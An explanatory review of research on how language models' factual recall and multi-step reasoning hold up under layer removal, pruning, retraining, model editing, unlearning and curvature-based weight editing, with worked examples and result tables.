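# How factual recall and multi-step reasoning in language models withstand editing, ablation and adversarial pressure

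## Recall, reasoning and the ways researchers damage them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. During training it stores facts, such as the year Franklin D. Roosevelt was born, and learns to solve problems that take several steps, such as school arithmetic exercises. To study how these two abilities relate inside the network, researchers often damage or alter part of a model and compare the effects on each, much as neurologists study patients with brain injuries.

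A company that shrinks a model to run it more cheaply wants to know which abilities the model will lose first, and a developer who deletes dangerous knowledge wants to know whether the model can recover it by reasoning. Most of the experiments use openly published models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights), because the work requires direct access to those numbers. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and results from the smaller ones may not apply to them.

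### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token.

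Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. At each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. If a question mentions the film *Jaws* near the beginning, a head can copy information about the film to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer.

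The other part is the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this block as a key-value memory, in which a neuron's incoming weights (the key) respond to a pattern in the text and its outgoing weights (the value) are what the block then adds to the vector. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and the memory reading makes them an obvious place to look for facts.

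The attention heads and the feed-forward block each add their output to the vector that enters them. If x is the vector entering a layer, attention turns it into m = x + A(x), where A(x) is the output of the attention heads and also draws on earlier positions. The feed-forward block F then turns m into m + F(m). The vector is therefore a running total of the original token and everything the layers have added so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate.

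This is why a model can lose a layer and still produce text. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, remove a layer by setting all the weights in both its parts to zero. A(x) and F(m) then become zero, and the layer outputs x unchanged, apart from a rescaling step. The later layers still receive everything the earlier ones added and lack only the removed layer's contribution. However, their input is now unlike the inputs they received in training, and some of the drop in accuracy may come from that mismatch.

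### Questions of recall and questions of reasoning

The most direct test of recall is a factual question with no supporting text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named this task closed-book question answering in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They trained T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters, to answer questions such as "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" in this way. One of their question sets, TriviaQA, comes from quiz league websites and is used in many of the damage experiments. Scores on such sets can substantially understate what a model knows, because the marking accepts only the answers on a fixed list. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 rejected answers to real search queries, and judged 40 of them acceptable and another 17 of the questions unanswerable as posed.

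In open-book question answering, the prompt includes a text that contains the answer, whereas in closed-book the model must answer from memory. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tests the same questions both ways. For example, a model asked when anyone was last on the moon must recall "December 1972" unless the prompt supplies a sentence about the last moonwalk that gives the date. The models belong to nanochat, a family whose entire training text is public, so the researchers could restrict the comparison to questions whose answers occur in that text. A version with 1.9 billion parameters answered 19.6 percent correctly from memory and 46.8 percent with a passage of about 200 words in the prompt. Even with the right passage, the models did better on questions whose answers had also occurred in training, so open-book answering does not depend on reading alone.

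"Reasoning" is a looser label. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) groups arithmetic, logic and code comprehension as formal reasoning. Others use the word for answering questions that require linking several facts. An experiment on "reasoning" may test only one of these abilities, and they do not all respond to damage in the same way.

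Arithmetic tasks are usually word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced the standard set, GSM8K, which has 8,500 school problems that take between two and eight steps. In one problem, reprinted in *Dual-Track CoT* (2026), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total. This requires halving 48 to get 24 for May, then adding 48 and 24 to get 72, so an error in the division makes the total wrong. When a model writes out such steps before its answer, researchers call the text a chain of thought. Even here, the model may use recall, since it could have stored the fact that half of 48 is 24 instead of calculating it.

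Some logic puzzles require neither numbers nor facts about the world. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the example of evaluating "False or not (True) and False". By convention, "not" is evaluated first, then "and", then "or". So "not (True)" becomes False, "False and False" is False, and "False or False" is False. Code tasks are similar. For example, a model may have to work out that a program prints 16 after setting x to 2 and doubling it three times.

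Recall and reasoning are hard to separate in multi-hop questions, which require both. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" A model with no supporting text has to retrieve Steven Spielberg's name, then use it to retrieve his birth year, 1946. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) defines two-hop reasoning as retrieving facts and composing them into one inference. A model that lacks the facts cannot make that inference, however good it is at combining facts.

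Recalling the individual facts is not enough for multi-step reasoning either. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-step chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and tested them on three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered almost every single-fact question correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined ones. They tended to stop halfway, for instance answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Researchers usually call this shortfall the compositionality gap.

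Detkov and colleagues tested recall and reasoning separately. They built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and did not let the models write out intermediate steps. In one condition, the prompt listed the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, so the models could not rely on memory. In another, the models had to recall the facts themselves, and the researchers counted only chains for which the model had already answered a question about each fact correctly. The three large open models reported in detail (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) always linked two facts correctly when the prompt supplied them. From memory, they linked two facts correctly in 37 to 64 percent of cases, and four or more facts in at most 12 percent.

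So these models can link two facts, but they often fail when they must also recall them. This makes it hard to tell what a damage experiment has broken. If an altered model gets the *Jaws* question wrong, it may have lost the fact about the director, the fact about the year, or the ability to connect them. The researcher has to ask for each fact separately to find out which.

### Ways of damaging a model

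Ablation disables part of a model to show what that part does. Researchers replace the output of a neuron, attention head or layer with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt (resampling). In patching, the replacement comes from a prompt they chose deliberately, such as the first half of a two-hop question.

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the original activations. Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons in a small model that was choosing between two possible capitals, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27 percent. Replacing the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons' output was nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed a signal that the model relied on, but there was no sign that this signal carried information specific to Paris. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros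 can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. They also note that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so an ablation can understate what the missing component does.

Pruning permanently removes weights or whole layers, usually to make the model smaller. The operation can be identical to an ablation, since both can zero a layer, but people who prune a model want it to still work afterwards.

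Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for one chosen fact and otherwise behaves as before. This is difficult because other answers depend on that fact and should change with it. Detkov and colleagues describe a model that has learned that X is now president and could already name X's spouse, but cannot name the president's spouse.

Unlearning means training a model further or changing its weights to try to remove chosen knowledge. BalancedSubnet, a method Merullo and colleagues use for comparison, searches for weights to switch off so that the model predicts one collection of text, the forget set, badly and another, the retain set, about as well as before.

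Misleading prompts do not change the model's weights. Researchers add a false statement, a wrong hint or unrelated text to the question and check whether the answer changes. Gu and colleagues found that even irrelevant passages lowered accuracy on questions whose answers were in the training text.

### Describing the damage

A model's starting score varies by task, so researchers often report retention, the score after an intervention divided by the score before it. After one edit by Merullo and colleagues, a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, a loss of 7.6 percentage points and a retention of about 67.5 percent (15.8/23.4). A model that dropped from 80 to 72.4 percent would lose the same 7.6 points but retain 90.5 percent. Among other flaws, retention ignores how many answers a model would get right by guessing.

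If an intervention ruins arithmetic but leaves trivia untouched, the two may depend on different parts of the model, or arithmetic may just be more delicate, so that almost any damage of that size would impair it first. The first explanation is much safer if another intervention harms trivia and spares arithmetic. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the prototype, in which patients with damage to Broca's area of the brain have trouble producing speech and patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

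Han and colleagues apply this logic to six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, well above the usual size in this field. They find the neurons that matter most for one task, disable them, and test the model on 45 other tasks. The tasks cover language as well as formal, social and physical reasoning, so the study does not directly compare closed-book recall with any of these.

Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that a model has one module for facts and another for reasoning. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites many studies in which distributed networks without separable components produce double dissociations. In one simulation, a small network pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some lesions hurt its reading of concrete words more, and others hurt its reading of abstract words more, although it had no separate part for either.

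When a model can no longer name the director of *Jaws* after unlearning, the knowledge may be suppressed, meaning the name is still in the weights but the model fails to express it, or erased, meaning the name is no longer there. A closed-book test cannot distinguish the two, since the model fails it either way. If a reworded question or a little further training brings Spielberg back, the knowledge was only suppressed. Erasure is harder to establish, because a better recovery attempt might succeed where others have failed.

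Two 2025 studies reached opposite results on whether recall or reasoning is more easily damaged. Nepal and colleagues removed single layers and found that reasoning, tested with mathematics problems, declined far more than closed-book recall. Merullo and colleagues removed weight directions that few inputs use and found that closed-book recall declined while logical reasoning barely changed, although arithmetic declined at least as much as recall.

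## Removing whole layers

Removing layers is one of the simplest ways to make a language model faster, and early results suggested that it cost little. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven open models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters by looking for the layers that change the residual stream least. For every run of consecutive layers, they compared the vector x that enters the run with the vector y that leaves it, using the angular distance

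d = (1/π) arccos( x · y / (|x| |y|) )

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 when they are at right angles. The researchers deleted the run of layers with the smallest distance, which was usually deep in the model but ended before the last layer. They then trained the shortened model briefly on web text to repair the join.

Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions covering general knowledge and problem solving. The Llama-2 models kept most of their score until 45 to 55 percent of the layers were removed, then fell abruptly to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The same drop came at 35 percent for Mistral-7B and 20 percent for the Qwen models. A second test, BoolQ, gave similar results, but it supplies a passage with each question, so it measures open-book answering.

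The pruned models predicted ordinary web text slightly worse with each layer removed, so the deep layers still contributed to prediction. Gromov and colleagues considered whether these layers might support reasoning or might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers. When they tested both explanations on Llama-2-70B, scores on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K fell with any amount of pruning, while scores on MMLU with a chain of thought held up over a wide range. They took this as initial evidence that the deep layers support reasoning.

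The evidence was fairly weak. With a chain of thought, the unpruned model scored only about 43 percent on MMLU, against 69 percent without one, so pruning had less accuracy to remove. MMLU is also multiple choice, and recognizing the right answer among four is easier than recalling a name from memory.

### One layer at a time

To compare mathematics with closed-book recall, Nepal and colleagues zeroed each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in turn and tested the damaged model on 1,000 GSM8K problems, 500 harder problems from MATH500, and 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They did this for four variants of each model. One was the base model, which had only been pre-trained on general text. The other three were trained further, one to follow instructions, one on the output of a stronger reasoning model, and one by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

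Mathematics depended most on layer 23 of 28 in Qwen and on layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama. Removing one of these layers cut math accuracy by 60 to 80 percent from its original level, while the largest drops on TriviaQA were between 10 and 30 percent. The TriviaQA range probably leaves out the earliest layers, because the models could not write coherent text without layer 1 in Qwen or either of the first two layers in Llama, and so presumably could not have answered trivia questions.

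The same layers mattered in all four variants, and across all five difficulty levels and seven topics of the harder problems. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates this pattern and that later training leaves it in place. They also removed the attention heads and the feed-forward block of each critical layer separately. At Llama's layer 18, almost all of the loss came from removing the feed-forward block. At Llama's layer 15 and Qwen's layer 23, both parts contributed.

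In one of their sample problems, Qwen and Llama, each missing one layer, wrote fluent solutions with a sensible plan but wrong arithmetic. Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must work out how many hours she needs for 120 pages (the answer is 5). Without layer 23, Qwen correctly found that she reads 0.4 pages a minute and decided to divide 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. It then converted 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40. Llama without layer 15 also set the problem up properly but calculated 20/8 as 4.

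To look for a reason, Nepal and colleagues examined how the token vectors change from layer to layer. They grouped the vectors in a long prompt into clusters after the first layer, then measured how closely the clusters at each later layer matched the original ones. The match fell sharply around the critical layers on mathematics but stayed nearly constant on trivia. They conjecture that the critical layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. However, they used only one prompt for each task, and they note that the trivia prompt probably contained fewer kinds of token. The trivia result may therefore reflect the text of the prompt more than how the model recalls facts.

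The ablations produced only half of a double dissociation, so mathematics may just be more easily disrupted than trivia. Scoring was also stricter for mathematics, where the final answer had to be correct, than for trivia, where an accepted name could appear anywhere in the output. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing early layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions by at most 6 to 8 percentage points.

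### Long answers and short sums

A trivia answer takes a few words and a mathematics solution may take hundreds. This difference in length alone could make mathematics look fragile. If damage makes a model fail at one step in a hundred, it will still get a one-step answer right 99 percent of the time, but it will complete a hundred-step solution only about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

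Removing a few layers easily disrupts long solutions. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined only gradually, but its AIME24 score was close to zero once 10 percent of the layers were gone. The damaged models often got stuck repeating themselves. In the smaller model, s1.1-7B, removing one layer raised the share of answers that repeated the same long string at least ten times from 30 to 83 percent. Further training on worked solutions removed nearly all of this repetition, but the models still scored well below their original level on hard problems, so repetition was only part of the damage.

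In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 arithmetic questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?". They checked only whether the model scored the correct digit highest as the next token, so rambling or looping could not cause errors. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still lowered accuracy substantially, and these were broadly the same layers whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K.

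They later compared the two ways of answering on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven layers removed, a quarter of its depth. Accuracy fell from 96 to 37 percent on the first-token test, and from 80 to 22 percent when the model could write out an answer freely. The losses are almost equal (59 and 58 points), so writing out the answer added little to the damage on these short sums, though this may not hold for longer solutions.

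The test is limited because a wrong answer could have two causes. To answer "(7 + 5) - 6" in one token, a model must do two operations without writing down the 12 in between. A wrong answer might mean that it has lost the sum 7 + 5, which it may have memorized, or that it can no longer pass the result to the subtraction.

Removing layers harmed coding as well as arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found sharp drops on programming problems and GSM8K, while the quality of news summaries stayed about the same for most of the layers removed. In Qwen, removing layer 23 produced many more mismatched brackets. The model that had lost seven layers correctly supplied a single missing bracket at the end of a line of Python in 40 percent of 200 cases, compared with 85 percent before pruning.

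### Retraining a pruned model

If pruning only disturbs the connections between the remaining layers, some further training should restore the lost skill. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether mathematical skill would recover under favorable conditions. They removed seven layers from Qwen and eight each from Llama and Mistral, then retrained all the remaining weights (full fine-tuning) on GSM8K's own training problems, using about 54,000 solutions that the unpruned version of each model had written.

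With training, Llama's test score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning. Qwen rose from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 before pruning, and Mistral reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1. These are the best test scores at any point in the training, so they slightly overstate the recovery. Mistral also learned from worse examples, since only 42.6 percent of the solutions its unpruned version wrote were correct, compared with 94.3 percent for Qwen and 86.0 percent for Llama. Bad examples therefore cannot explain much of Qwen's and Llama's shortfall.

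Nobody ran the matching experiment of retraining a pruned model on trivia and testing it on new trivia questions. It would be an odd test anyway because, unlike training on word problems, which helps with new ones, training on one set of facts does not teach a model others.

The nearest comparison comes from Shrestha and colleagues' tests on both GSM8K and MMLU after a broader retraining on general instructions. Llama without a quarter of its layers kept nearly all of its MMLU score (66.8 percent, from about 68) but fell from 79.3 to 60.1 percent on GSM8K. Qwen kept about 55 percent of its MMLU score (40.4 percent, from about 74) and 33 percent of its GSM8K score, but guessing alone would earn 25 percent on MMLU. After subtracting 25 points from both MMLU scores, Qwen's retention was only 31 percent, about the same as on GSM8K. Layer pruning therefore does not always spare knowledge, even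 in models of similar size.

Recovery looks better after much more retraining. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, cut Llama-3.1-8B from 32 layers to 16. They made a second model of the same size, 4.5 billion parameters, by narrowing all 32 layers instead. They then trained both on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original's predictions. On GSM8K the shallow model scored 16.8 percent and the narrow one 41.2, against 48.6 for the original. On MMLU they scored 58.7 and 60.5, against 65.3.

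This is among the best evidence that depth matters more for mathematics than for knowledge, since the two small models had the same number of parameters and the same amount of training. However, it provides little evidence about particular layers, because a model with half as many layers can perform fewer sequential operations before it produces each token, which could hurt arithmetic whichever layers were missing.

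Shrestha and colleagues trained the published shallow model, which they call Minitron, further, and it reached 23.9 percent on GSM8K. On the first-token test, the original Llama had scored 58 percent and the pruned model 13 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing a digit. The further training did not restore the lost accuracy. The researchers treat this as only suggestive because Minitron differs from their own pruned models in several ways.

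But Sreenivas and colleagues had trained the shallow model further, first on mathematics and code, then on instructions and on preferred answers. It then scored 71.1 percent on GSM8K and 61.2 on MMLU, against 83.8 and 69.4 for the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. It therefore kept almost the same share of the full model's score on each test, 85 percent on GSM8K and 88 percent on MMLU. A model with half its layers missing can do school arithmetic problems with enough suitable training. The failures that Shrestha and colleagues report show how hard recovery is with little computing power, as they acknowledge. Their main experiments used a single graphics processor. It remains unclear whether the extra training revived the old skill or taught a new one.

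### Models that mix two mechanisms

Some newer models combine ordinary attention with mechanisms that use less computation by keeping a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) switched off all of one mechanism at a time in two such hybrids, both with fewer than a billion parameters. Each layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B uses one mechanism or the other, while every layer of Falcon-H1-0.5B uses both in parallel.

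Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 35 percent to zero whichever mechanism was removed, and Falcon's fell from 40 percent to 3 percent or zero. Scores on TruthfulQA, the study's test of factuality, changed little. Qwen lost at most about 5 points, and Falcon gained up to 4. At first sight, this looks like the same split between reasoning and facts.

TruthfulQA is a weak test of recall, though. Its questions target popular misconceptions, so a model can score badly because it has learned a common falsehood, and damage that removes the falsehood can raise its score. The two models also started at 28.5 and 22.3 percent, roughly what guessing would score with four or five options, so their scores had little room to fall. On MMLU, both models fell from well above guessing to about 25 percent or below, which shows that switching off a whole mechanism destroyed measurable knowledge as well as mathematical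 ability.

When Borobia and colleagues removed a whole mechanism, average benchmark scores were nearly identical to those after removing the same number of components at random. The damage was probably too severe to reveal much about factual recall or multi-step reasoning.

In a milder and more informative ablation of Falcon, Borobia and colleagues switched off one mechanism at a time in only the middle third of the layers. Without attention there, the model scored 44.1 percent on MMLU (down from 56.8) and zero on GSM8K. Without the other mechanism, it scored 45.4 percent on MMLU but 28 percent on GSM8K. Removing attention therefore did much more harm to mathematics but only slightly more to MMLU, which is hard to explain by general fragility. The zero comes from only 50 problems, so the true figure could be a few percent, but the gap in GSM8K scores is too large to be due to chance. It is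 unknown whether the gap holds in bigger models.

### Does reasoning sit in special layers?

Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on specialized layers, but their sample errors suggest more narrowly that the missing layers mostly did arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the unpruned Qwen and 100 from the version that had lost seven layers and received general retraining. Logic errors made up 67 of the first hundred and 66 of the second, while purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23, which Shrestha and colleagues read as a shift towards calculation errors.

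But these are shares of the wrong answers, and the pruned model gave far more of them. It answered 29.4 percent of the problems correctly, against 89.4 percent before. Multiplying each share by the error rate gives the number of mistakes per 100 problems:

| Type of mistake | Unpruned Qwen | Pruned and retrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 7.1 | 46.6 |
| Arithmetic only | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| Both | 0.1 | 3.5 |
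| Answer missed or badly formatted | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Of the 60 additional errors, about 40 were errors of logic alone and about 18 involved arithmetic. These numbers are rough because each sample had only 100 answers, but they suggest that arithmetic accounts for under a third of this model's new errors and that pruning also damaged its ability to set up a problem. The balance may differ when only one layer is missing, as in the Joy example, but nobody has published a similar count for that case.

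The evidence conflicts on where in the network reasoning happens. Wang and colleagues also removed each layer in turn from both of their models, and found that almost every removal did noticeable harm on AIME24. They conclude that reasoning draws on nearly all layers. Their result may differ from that of Nepal and colleagues because the problems were different. A slightly damaged model can still solve a school problem that takes a few steps, so only the most harmful removals clearly lower its score, whereas a competition problem takes thousands of tokens of working, which gives even slight damage many chances to cause a mistake. If so, layers 15, 18 and 23 are the most important of many that contribute. They may also matter because later layers depend heavily on their output, which would make them critical even if no reasoning happens in them.

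None of these layer-removal studies tested facts as strictly as Shrestha and colleagues tested sums, which would mean removing the same layers and checking the next token. They therefore can't show that the critical layers matter more for sums than for facts. The closest precedent is *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which measures what individual layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, contribute to the scores for the next token. It uses prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the next token is "baseball", but has no matching set of sums.

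*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also measures the probability of the correct fact, but it disrupts the subject of the sentence and then restores the normal output of one layer or several neighboring ones. This tests whether those layers can bring the fact back, not whether the model can do without them. Restoring a single layer had very little effect under the older version of the method. That would fit with facts being spread over several layers, and with TriviaQA accuracy surviving the loss of any one of them, but it doesn't show how well Qwen without layer 23 would predict the first token of a fact.

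## Removing weight directions that few inputs use

Removing a layer takes away everything it contributes, for every kind of input. Merullo and colleagues removed smaller parts of a model to stop it from reciting training passages word for word. They split individual weight matrices into many small components, estimated how much the model's predictions on ordinary text depend on each one, and deleted those that mattered least on average. This largely stopped the recitation, but it also harmed other abilities, to very different degrees.

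In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an article for general readers published by their employer, Goodfire, the researchers relate the study to a suggestion by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He thinks models might do better with less stored knowledge, provided they kept a "cognitive core". An edit that deleted facts and left reasoning intact would be a step in that direction.

### Sharp for one passage, flat for many

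Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to many weights at once, such as raising one weight by three units for every unit that another falls. Curvature describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. If moving a distance δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², the curvature in that direction is h.

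Earlier researchers found that the loss on a single memorized example is often sharply curved. Reciting a passage exactly depends on precise weight values, so a small change to them spoils it. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many inputs, which makes directions used for memorization look flatter than those that many inputs use. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a single memorized passage and zero on the other 999 texts, while a second direction, which helps with grammar, has a curvature of 2 on all 1,000. On the memorized passage, the first direction is 50 times as sharp as the second, but averaged over all the texts, its curvature is only 0.1, a twentieth of the second direction's.

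Averaging over examples is better described as diluting each example's sharp directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, but the kind of curvature they measure is never negative, so it cannot cancel. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, estimate that averaging divides the curvature of a direction that only one sample uses by roughly the number of samples.

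Directions used for a general skill that few texts require, such as adding two-digit numbers, would also have low average curvature. Low curvature therefore does not prove that a direction stores memorized text.

### How the edit works

Calculating all the curvature exactly is impractical because it requires a table with an entry for every pair of weights. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its table would have about two quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces this table with two much smaller ones that have about 137 million entries in total.

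To build the two tables, they ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the vector a that enters it and the gradient g, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each of W's outputs. The activation covariance A is the average of a aᵀ over all tokens, and the gradient covariance G is the average of g gᵀ. For the gradients, they sampled the "correct" next token from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labeled data.

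Each table has eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue. For A, the eigenvalue μ shows how strong the inputs typically are along that direction. For G, the eigenvalue λ shows how sensitive the loss is to the outputs along that direction. If the columns of U_A and U_G are the two sets of eigenvectors, the researchers can rewrite the weight matrix as

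C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

The coefficient C_ij states how strongly W converts input direction j into output direction i. Every such pair gets a score, its curvature mass, which is the product λ_i μ_j. The researchers rank the pairs by this score and keep the highest until together they hold a chosen share of the total. They set all other coefficients to zero and rebuild the matrix as

W′ = U_G (C ⊙ M) U_Aᵀ

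where M contains a 1 for each pair they keep and a 0 for each pair they delete, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs has four pairs. If G has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 5 and 0.4, the scores are as follows.

| Eigenvalue of G | Eigenvalue of A | Curvature mass | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 84.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 92.6% |
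| 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% |

A threshold of 60 percent keeps only the first pair, and a threshold of 90 percent keeps two pairs. The thresholds are percentages of curvature, so retaining 60 percent can mean deleting well over 40 percent of the components, as it does here.

The score leaves out the coefficient C_ij. Deleting a component moves the weights by C_ij, which should raise the loss by about ½ λ_i μ_j C_ij². If the coefficient were 0.1 for the first pair in the table and 3 for the last, deleting the first would raise the loss by 0.25 and deleting the last by 1.8, but the edit would still delete the last and keep the first. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public project to reproduce the study on a smaller model, proposes multiplying the score by C_ij² as a comparison. It lists only the results expected from the original study, so it is unclear whether the change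 would affect which abilities survive.

### What the model lost

Merullo and colleagues chose the OLMo-2 model family because its training text is public, so they could search it for passages the model had memorized. They edited the 7-billion-parameter version, in the feed-forward blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25 out of 32. In each block, they edited the two matrices before the neurons, the gate and up projections, but not the one after them, the down projection. They kept 60 percent of the curvature mass.

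They tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens of a memorized passage and checking whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. The unedited model did so for 99.9 percent of the passages, which the researchers had selected because it could recite them, and the edited model did so for 3.4 percent. They also asked the model to supply the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit. The edit lowered the success rate on these from 99.9 to 16.1 percent.

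General text prediction declined much less. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, so the model went from being about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens to about 23. The declines on the other tests were in between.

| Kind of task | Retention |
|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
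| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The most convincing evidence about recall comes from asking the same TriviaQA questions with and without the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. After the removal, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent without the page, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent with it. The model has to understand the question and write out a name in both cases, so most of the loss without the page must come from retrieving the fact.

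A comparison with the unlearning method BalancedSubnet suggests that general damage to prediction does not by itself explain the curvature edit's harm to trivia and mathematics. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity to 23.59, slightly higher than the curvature edit did, yet the model kept 98 percent of its TriviaQA score and 90 percent of its GSM8K score, compared with 83 and 66 percent after the curvature edit.

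However, BalancedSubnet is an imperfect control. On Relations, a set of simple factual prompts about countries, companies and the like, its score fell from 74.9 percent to either 26.8 or 0.268 percent, depending on whether the published figure of 0.268 is a fraction or a percentage. This version of the model also answers some prompts by repeating the word "measure", so its errors may have little to do with lost facts. A better control would delete random components from the same three layers until perplexity reached the same level.

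Curvature may not be essential for suppressing recitation. The researchers also tried truncating the singular value decomposition, which ranks the parts of a matrix by size and needs no data about how the model uses them. With the best settings they found, the model recited 3.0 percent of the training passages and 17.5 percent of the quotations, almost the same as after the curvature edit, at a slightly lower perplexity. Their benchmark comparison covers only the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet, so it doesn't show whether this simpler edit would also harm facts and sums while sparing logic.

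### How well logic survived

Many of the logic results come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks. The individual scores are more mixed than the average retention suggests.

| Task | Score from guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 50% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Working out who is lying | 50% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 33% | 56.4% | 60.8% |
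| Ordering seven objects from clues | 14% | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| Tracking three objects as people swap them | 33% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Tracking seven objects as people swap them | 14% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Counting objects in a list | Low | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | Near 0% | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The model could barely do the swapping tasks before the edit, so their high retention doesn't show that the edit preserved any ability. The first four tasks are better evidence, because the model scored well above guessing both before and after the edit. The apparent improvements are too small to show a real gain. On Boolean expressions, the edited model gave 12 more correct answers out of 250, which could be chance.

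Merullo and colleagues show one of these improvements, on the expression "False or not (True) and False". The unedited model answered True and the edited model answered False, which is correct. But both models grouped the expression incorrectly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as True when it is False. The edited model still reached the right answer because it then joined this result to the final False with "and", which gives False whatever comes before it.

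Scores on counting and arithmetic tasks in the same collection fell sharply. The score also fell, from 70.8 to 62.4 percent, on a task where the model has to work out whether following a series of directions leads back to the start. This task has no explicit sums, but it is hard to solve without adding up steps.

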